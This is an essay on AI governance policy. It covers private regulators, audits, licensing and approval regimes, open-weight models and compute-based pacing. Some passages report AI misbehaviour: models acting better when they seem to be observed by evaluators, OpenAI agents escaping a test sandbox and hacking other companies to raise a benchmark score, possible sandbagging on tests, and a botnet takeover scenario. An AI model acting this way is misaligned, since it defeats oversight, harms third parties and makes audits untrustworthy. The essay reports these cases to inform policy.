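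1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private organizations develop methods for achieving those outcomes, and the government licenses the ones whose methods look adequate.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients and checks that they meet them.
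5. The government monitors the results and takes away the license of any regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators that would write the rules as well as check that companies follow them, whereas an auditor usually checks a company against someone else's rules. They hoped that competition between these regulators would produce cheaper and better ways to keep AI safe.

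Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a related idea called independent verification organizations. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let developers seek certification from approved private bodies in return for some protection in lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could have chosen not to apply. Hadfield and Clark's version would require every developer to buy regulatory services from a private provider.

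Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, raised a similar worry that without a credible market, careless AI auditors would undercut careful ones.

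Competition rewards strictness only if a lenient regulator expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose leniency brings in extra profit *G* each year, the license is worth *V*, and the government has a probability *p* each year of noticing and revoking it. A regulator that cares only about money will be strict if:

*p* × *V* > *G*

If leniency earned the regulator an extra $3 million a year and its license was worth $30 million, the government would need more than a 10% chance of catching it each year to deter it.

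A government may be able to judge regulators by their results when the harms are common, such as minor accidents with self-driving cars. This is much harder for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one have ten clients each. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each of the lenient regulator's clients has a 1% chance. The strict regulator has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe (0.999^50), and the lenient one still has a 60% chance (0.99^50). The government would often be unable to tell them apart before a catastrophe happened.

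The government would have to judge private regulators by near misses, or retest some of their clients' models. This would require some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark hoped to leave to the market, though checking a sample of models takes fewer people than supervising every developer.

The threat to revoke a private regulator's license also has to be believable. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained, and governments have had good reason to avoid losing another. A market with ten developers might support two or three private regulators, each dependent on a few clients it couldn't risk offending. The government would also need to stop developers from hiding a bad result by switching regulators, which it could do by requiring the old regulator to pass its findings to the new one.

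If a single body did all the testing, developers could not shop around for an auditor. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. A federal agency has to approve that body's rules. Without a similar check, an AI body could easily come to serve the companies that fund it.

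### Illinois and the White House accord

No government has built a full regulatory market for frontier AI. Illinois has gone furthest among the American states by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster described this as the first state law of its kind. The delay gives auditors time to hire and train people, but developers may release several generations of models before the first audit.

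The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described in detail. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Each company should:

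- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of reading the reports and making sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards should follow by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the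 companies "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. An auditor who starts by December 31 may therefore have no company standards to check against for the first month.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these questions open. A company could meet the deadline by commissioning a thorough audit lasting months, or by hiring the firm that helped design its controls and asking it a few narrow questions. Stan noted that the accord sets no date for auditors to finish, and none of its deadlines concerns publishing their findings.

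A company that misses the date faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The meeting started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February, so the task force will be able to see which companies met the dates before it finishes.

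Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does seem to add some, but only a little. A promise with a date is easier to check, and a company that broke it would embarrass itself and annoy the administration. But companies can hire an auditor very easily, and they decide what the auditor will do.

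### Government staff inside the company

Government testers don't depend on a client's fees, and they can have access to secret intelligence about weapons and foreign spies that a private auditor would struggle to get. British and American officials tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards at the companies' invitation. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would place government evaluators inside AI companies by law.

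Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in September 2026 for outside evaluators. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collected several objections, most of which also apply to government staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that auditors given a million documents get no more done than auditors given none, and that they mainly need to talk to people. But evaluators who have a desk in the office and join the staff for Friday drinks may find it hard to criticize them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

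Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would weaken their friendships with company staff, though each move would waste some of what they had learned. Rotation wouldn't reduce political pressure. An administration that wants American companies to beat China's might not welcome a finding that delays a leading model, and another might use its testers to harass a company it dislikes. Private audits would therefore be useful even alongside a strong government team, because the auditors and government testers could expose each other's mistakes.

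The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommended a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. If constant, deep supervision cost $5 million per company, supervising ten companies would use $50 million of that. A national government can afford this, but it would leave CAISI rather little for its other work.

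### Experts, secrets and false reassurance

Finding qualified auditors may be harder than funding them. Chiodo thought an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can properly audit a job they don't understand. Frontier companies want the same experts and can pay them very well. If a law required deep audits tomorrow, inexperienced auditors would probably do many of them. But only a few companies need the deepest audits. Auditors can also share specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggested, with one organization leading and others handling subjects such as biology or computer security. The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase in audits, as Illinois is doing, rather than give up on them.

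Companies also fear that auditors will leak secrets. The danger is serious, but other industries already deal with it. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a small separate team see confidential records and keep that team out of business decisions. AI auditors could work on the company's premises, using computers that the company monitors.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. One solution is to run the test in a secure section of a computer chip, where the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see the questions. Brundage and colleagues described a trial of this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, but it has so far been tried only on small systems that customers don't use.

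Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold findings or refuse access. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thought any right to redact conceded too much. A reasonable compromise would be to send the full report to a regulator and let the auditors state publicly whether the redactions hide anything important. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions from the refusal.

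The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer. Desai warned that customers may take a favorable report on a few safeguards as an endorsement of the whole system. Honest auditors may also be wrong. Krywko described a study in which the research organization Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who they appeared to be working for. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognized the user. An auditor could therefore see somewhat better behavior than the public does and have no way to notice.

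Clear labels would solve part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and level of assurance, and want its conclusions to expire automatically when important assumptions no longer hold. A law could forbid companies to advertise an audit without this information. Even with such a law, results could still be wrong because a model behaved differently for auditors, a problem developers would also face when testing their own models.

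## Permission before research or release

Even a thorough audit doesn't keep a dangerous model off the market if the developer is free to release it anyway. Under an approval regime, the developer has to wait for permission. The main difference from weaker rules is that the developer has to show the model is safe, rather than the regulator having to show it is dangerous.

| Rule | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
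|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | The developer must run the tests but need not prove that the model is safe | The developer decides |
| Power to halt | The government must show that the model is too dangerous | The release goes ahead |
| Approval regime | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model waits |

If a model is plainly harmless or plainly dangerous, a power to halt and an approval regime should lead to the same result, provided that officials notice the danger in time. The results differ when the evidence is mixed, as it was when Anthropic's experts disagreed about how close Mythos 5.1 came to replacing weapons specialists. With this evidence, a government that had to prove danger to halt the model would probably have failed, but a developer that had to prove safety to get approval might have failed too.

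The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

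The strength of a permission requirement depends on how much proof it demands and when, as well as on who has to supply it. An authority that approved every model whose developer had filled in the right form would be a weaker check than an official who could halt a model on reasonable suspicion. If permission is required before training, there is no model to test, so the authority has to judge the developer's plans, security and record. If it is required before release, the authority can test the model, but by then the developer may have used it internally for months.

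### Review boards and a treaty

Yampolskiy and Fox based their proposal on the institutional review boards that approve experiments on people at American universities. These boards have at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. They approve an experiment only if the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted similar boards to examine AI projects for their potential to lead to AGI. Depending on the danger, a board could supervise a project, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it. The boards would also encourage safety research.

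The comparison has a serious flaw because, under federal rules, university boards must not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. They consider whether a volunteer might react badly to a drug, but not how people might use the discovery. A board for AGI would mostly have to consider those long-range effects. It would also need some power over companies. University boards have power largely because the federal government pays for research and can withdraw the money, whereas frontier developers rely mainly on investors and customers.

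In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner proposed a federal catastrophic-risk board to which scientists in specified dangerous fields would have to submit their projects. A national board could bind companies, and they could not look for a more lenient one. Posner wanted such decisions to weigh costs against benefits. He valued the loss of all human life at $600 trillion, so a one-in-ten-million chance of it each year would count as a cost of $60 million a year. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability for an AGI project.

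Wilson's treaty would apply to whole technologies instead of single projects. Once its experts found reasonable grounds for concern, member states would have to regulate the research or temporarily suspend it. Wilson also wanted ethics bodies for researchers, monitoring for misuse and some oversight of scientific publications. The threshold for action is deliberately low, since the experts would not have to show that a disaster was likely. They could probably find reasonable grounds for concern about frontier AI today, but that finding would not settle how strict the response should be, and states would then argue over whether mild regulation was enough.

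Yampolskiy and Fox came closest to proposing a true approval regime. Posner's board would review projects before they began, but could refuse only those it found to pose an undue risk. Wilson's experts would also have to find a problem before states had to act, though the threshold would be low.

### The June 2026 withdrawals

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases a frontier model. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026)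 discusses how the voluntary framework has worked.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans too, and did not restore them until July 1.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The company did not think this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By July 8 the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch.

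*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because the administration now in effect decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic has a strong reason to treat a request as an order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

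The order does not legally require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and the government would need some other legal basis to stop a release. But in practice the burden of proof shifted to the developer for GPT-5.6, which was not released until officials were satisfied. Outsiders can't tell how far this has continued. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and in October Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question.

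Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. That seems right, since under a licensing law a developer would at least know beforehand what it had to show and could challenge a refusal.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would create a legal power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

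| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who may block | The government, if a model is dangerous | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
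| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |

Only the MONITOR Act is clearly an approval regime. The FRONTIER Act contains a power to halt, but its original July version set a demanding condition for using it. The Commerce Secretary would have needed a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, although a provisional order could come sooner, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's text, Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk much as California does. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" is difficult because a model that could teach thousands of people to make a weapon is very dangerous even if nobody can point to a particular attack about to happen.

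The SAFE AI Act falls between the other two. Developers would have to meet government-written standards, and the evaluators would test models before internal and external deployment. The act would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, and it has its own liability rule. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups had urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding standards. The SAFE AI Act comes much closer to that request than the FRONTIER Act does.

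Its main weakness is that most measures would not start for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in September and November, and at that rate it would release about nine more before the standards applied. The regulator does need some of this time to hire people and write the standards. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the emergency power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so it might not cover slower risks during the wait.

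Any of these systems would need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that a testing requirement constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with releases. It also argued that with about five frontier companies, government tests could be faster and more independent than private ones. If five companies each released a model every two months and each review occupied one team for four weeks, there would be 30 reviews a year. One team could do 13, so the government would need three teams. With only one team, models would wait in a queue if release required approval, and most would be released without a review if the government had only a power to halt them.

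### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft among lawmakers, which Politico revealed on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The procedure would be as follows:

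1. Evaluators who have registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides.

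Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out the case against the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override several state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Since the department could never set safety standards, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

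Some critics also accused the bill of letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). This is unfair because the threshold refers to a risk, so officials would not have to wait for anyone to die. California's law uses the same numbers.

The best argument for the draft is the way officials imposed the export controls in June. Politico reported that they acted after hectic phone calls with Anthropic's executives. Under the draft, officials would have had to persuade a judge, and no department other than Commerce could have suspended the models. Hashim also thought that the draft handled company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the original FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to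 revise it.

The draft still goes too far in protecting developers. A judge can check officials without hearing the whole case before they act. Congress could let the department suspend a model for two weeks on written grounds, then require a judge's approval for anything longer. The Center for American Progress wanted a similar temporary power to restrict models, with judicial review. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had a hearing within weeks, and a truly dangerous model would not have stayed available while lawyers prepared the case.

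### What each kind of mistake costs

Any rule for blocking models will sometimes hold back a safe model or let through a dangerous one. Suppose that 1% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| Passed | 1 | 891 | 0.1% |

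More than nine in ten flagged models are safe, although the test is fairly accurate, because there are so many more safe models for it to flag by mistake. It may still make sense to block them all. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a safe model and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Blocking the flagged models prevents nine disasters and delays 99 safe models, so it is worthwhile if:

9*L* > 99*D*, or *L* > 11*D*

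Also holding back the models that passed would prevent one more disaster but delay another 891 safe models, so it is worthwhile only if *L* > 891*D*.

If a delay costs $1 billion, the right rule depends on the size of the disaster:

- **$5 billion:** release even the flagged models, because blocking them would cost $99 billion and save $45 billion.
- **$100 billion:** block the flagged models, which saves $900 billion, and release the rest.
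- **$1 trillion:** release nothing until someone invents a better test.

People can therefore agree completely about a test and still want opposite rules. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is human extinction will want to hold back almost everything that isn't proven safe, while someone who expects ordinary accidents will see the delay as mostly wasted time.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only 0.1% of models are dangerous, fewer than 1% of the flagged ones are, and blocking them is worthwhile only if a disaster does at least 111 times as much harm as a delay. A second test would help. If 1% of models are dangerous and the second test is as accurate as the first but makes its mistakes independently, about 45% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But blocking only those models would let through almost twice as many dangerous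 ones as using the first test alone, and two tests of the same model could easily make the same mistakes.

Drug regulators face the same choice with much better data. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. The usual American standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. They calculated that the best figure would be 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. A single approval standard for every frontier model would probably also be too strict in some cases and too lax in others, so a regulator should demand more evidence about the abilities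 that could do the most damage.

### Incumbents and officials

Licensing may help the companies that already have licenses. A large developer can pay lawyers and evaluators while it waits for a license, but a startup might run out of money. Large companies also employ the experts whom officials consult, so the official standard may gradually become whatever those companies already do, which economists call regulatory capture. CSIS recalled that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models early in the debate.

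A threshold based on spending would protect most small companies, but not a well-funded challenger about to cross it. A strict time limit on reviews would help such a challenger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act called for an annual report to Congress on whether the verification organizations were still independent of the AI industry.

The large companies have not asked for strict licensing lately. OpenAI objected to making government access the default, and Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a model. At the moment, regulatory capture seems more likely to produce a weak law than one that is too strict.

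Political misuse is a more serious worry. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration secretly giving new models to the Republican National Committee but not to its Democratic counterpart before an election, or a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute feared that conditions for approval might expand from safety to restrictions on speech. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, so a punitive motive for the June controls was at least plausible. The Center for American Progress accepted that the controls might also have been legitimate, but outsiders could not tell because no criteria had been published.

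But officials used that power without any licensing statute, so refusing to pass one does not remove the danger. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and access to the courts. The Center for American Progress also suggested that Congress might be able to override a restriction.

Approving a model automatically when officials miss a deadline would keep them from punishing a company by doing nothing. American drug law worked this way in 1960, when an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly sending the application back as incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

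The main advantage of an approval regime is that officials can block a product without proving it harmful, as Frances Kelsey of the FDA did with thalidomide. But a vindictive official could block a safe product in the same way. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962, which gave reviewers more time but companies less protection. For AI, a reasonable compromise seems to be a deadline that officials can extend once, if they give written reasons that a court can review.

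### Harmless work and free inquiry

Ethics boards show how approval can slow down work that endangers nobody. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 clinics for American veterans. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

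The ethics boards reached different decisions about the same study, so some of them must have been wrong. The separate university boards that Yampolskiy and Fox envisaged for AGI would probably be just as inconsistent, and they would mostly delay researchers who could not afford to train a frontier model. This is a strong objection to their proposal, but a much weaker one to a single national regulator that reviews a few dozen models a year. Ethics boards may also prevent serious abuses, but researchers can't easily count injuries that never happened, so it is hard to say whether the delay is worth it.

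Many scientists also value free inquiry for its own sake, and discoveries often come from work whose importance nobody recognized beforehand. Wilson's oversight of publications would restrict this freedom directly. The 2026 bills mainly concern what frontier developers do with models, so they leave a mathematician free to publish a new training method. They could still affect some research, since some ideas can only be tested by training a very large model.

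In the United States, requiring permission before release also raises a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thought it unclear whether model weights are speech, but wanted any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. If courts decided that weights are speech, a regulator might not be able to block a release for long without going to court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let states license films only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to defend a refusal, and carried the burden of proof there. An AI licensing law that met those conditions would resemble Anthropic's draft. The government could argue that weights are a working part of a machine and, unlike films, could help someone build a weapon. The law would be easier to defend if it covered companies that run models for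 customers rather than the publication of weights.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasized that developers lose control of a model once they have done this. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in June because customers used it on servers the company controlled. A developer can't withdraw copies already on other people's computers, and users can often remove the safeguards from them.

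A power to halt is therefore nearly useless for an open-weight model after its release. In the earlier calculation, publishing the weights can greatly raise the loss from a mistake. Suppose a dangerous model does $5 billion of damage a month and a delay costs $1 billion. If the developer withdraws the model after one month, the loss is only five times the cost of the delay, which is too little to justify blocking every flagged model. If copies stay in use for two years, the loss is $120 billion, and blocking is clearly worthwhile.

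Delaying an open model may also do more harm than delaying a closed one, because outside researchers can study open models in ways that closed models don't allow, and small companies can build on them cheaply. A regulator could keep many of these benefits by requiring staged release. The developer would first offer the model through its own servers for a few months while outsiders tried to misuse it, and could publish the weights only if the outsiders found nothing serious. This would catch some dangers that testing before release had missed, while the developer could still switch the model off.

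American law may make it hard to require approval before open-weight models are released. Thorlin (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. An American rule also couldn't stop developers in other countries from publishing theirs. It could still delay the most dangerous releases while American companies were ahead, and give hospitals, utilities and software makers more time to prepare.

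## Limits on pace and required spending on safety

Pacing limits how fast developers can advance. An approval regime does not, because officials judge one model at a time, and a developer whose models all pass can go as fast as it likes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified capability level. Developers would still reach that level, but later, whereas under a permanent ban, such as the "relinquishment" that Bill Joy wanted, they never would.

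People disagree about whether a temporary pause counts as pacing. AI Futures Project included one among its proposals, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Leicht (2026) compared pacing to flattening a curve in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, and complained that nobody yet knew how it would work in practice. Carlsmith (2026) used a broader term, "capability restraint", in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

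### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

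The letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signers argued that AI might speed up its own development until nobody could understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The request is modest, which probably helps explain why so many people signed it. People can want these tools to exist whether they think a slowdown is overdue or hope it will never be necessary.

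On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together. They said in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei's essay followed about a week later. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

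Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that with current models, an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

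Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

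Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that the leading companies designed could easily protect their lead. This is a good reason for a government to set the limits, but officials would still have to decide what to limit.

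### A temporary pause

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the US government could impose on frontier developers. It suggested starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving their models, including internal ones. To enforce the pause, the government could require companies to use all their working computers to run existing models for customers. Auditors would not need to ask what an experiment was for, because any large experiment would break the rule.

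A company might defeat the purpose of the pause by stockpiling training data to use when it ended. It could also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, since some of that work takes little computing power. AI Futures Project conceded both points and described the pause as a stopgap. It wanted to let companies continue safety research during the pause, but this would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research. The group thought it might be best to skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

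### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of computing power. In AI Futures Project's example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company could keep earning money, and its safety researchers would get far more compute than they do now. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Gan also notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, which is one reason to make such a share compulsory.

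Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the share for customers. AI Futures Project thought interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough. A company could cheat by selling access to a friendly firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell it back. It could also train new models on its records of customers' conversations. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything they saved while serving customers.

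The share of compute reserved for safety is harder to check, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its projects than a regulator does. AI Futures Project proposes making the company publish the results, and by default the code, of everything it does with this compute. If a company used its safety share to develop a better training method, it would pay the whole cost, and its competitors could then use the method for free. It would therefore have little to gain from disguising capability research as safety research. The regulator would only have to check that the company had published the work, not decide whether it counted as safety research.

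The incentive is weaker if competitors are too far behind to use the method, or if the company can profit from it before publishing. Publication may also make the research less useful, because a company that doesn't want to reveal its most advanced systems may do its safety experiments on older ones, although the advanced systems most need study. AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capability research, and raise the share once the publication rules worked. The group was unsure of the details, and thought it might work about as well to have auditors classify the research privately and estimate how much it advanced capability.

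Officials would also test internal models to see whether the shares were slowing progress enough. A company could train its models to do badly on those tests, but AI Futures Project thought auditors could probably detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

The group also acknowledged that a fixed share adds most of its extra time early, while AI is still relatively weak. Time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

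In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), revised the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They proposed capping capability research directly, for example at 15% of compute, and roughly estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They thought this was "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should therefore use the year to arrange something more durable.

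The proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), explains how to check such a cap:

1. The company logs every job that its chips run, with who started it, how long it took and what data it used.
2. The company classifies each job as capability work or something else, using AI and human reviewers.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

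Any job that improves capability would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly argued in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that counting harmless work as capability research is a much smaller mistake than counting capability research as harmless. This version of the rule requires the judgment that full publication was meant to avoid. The company would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability work, which should expose at least the most obvious mislabeling.

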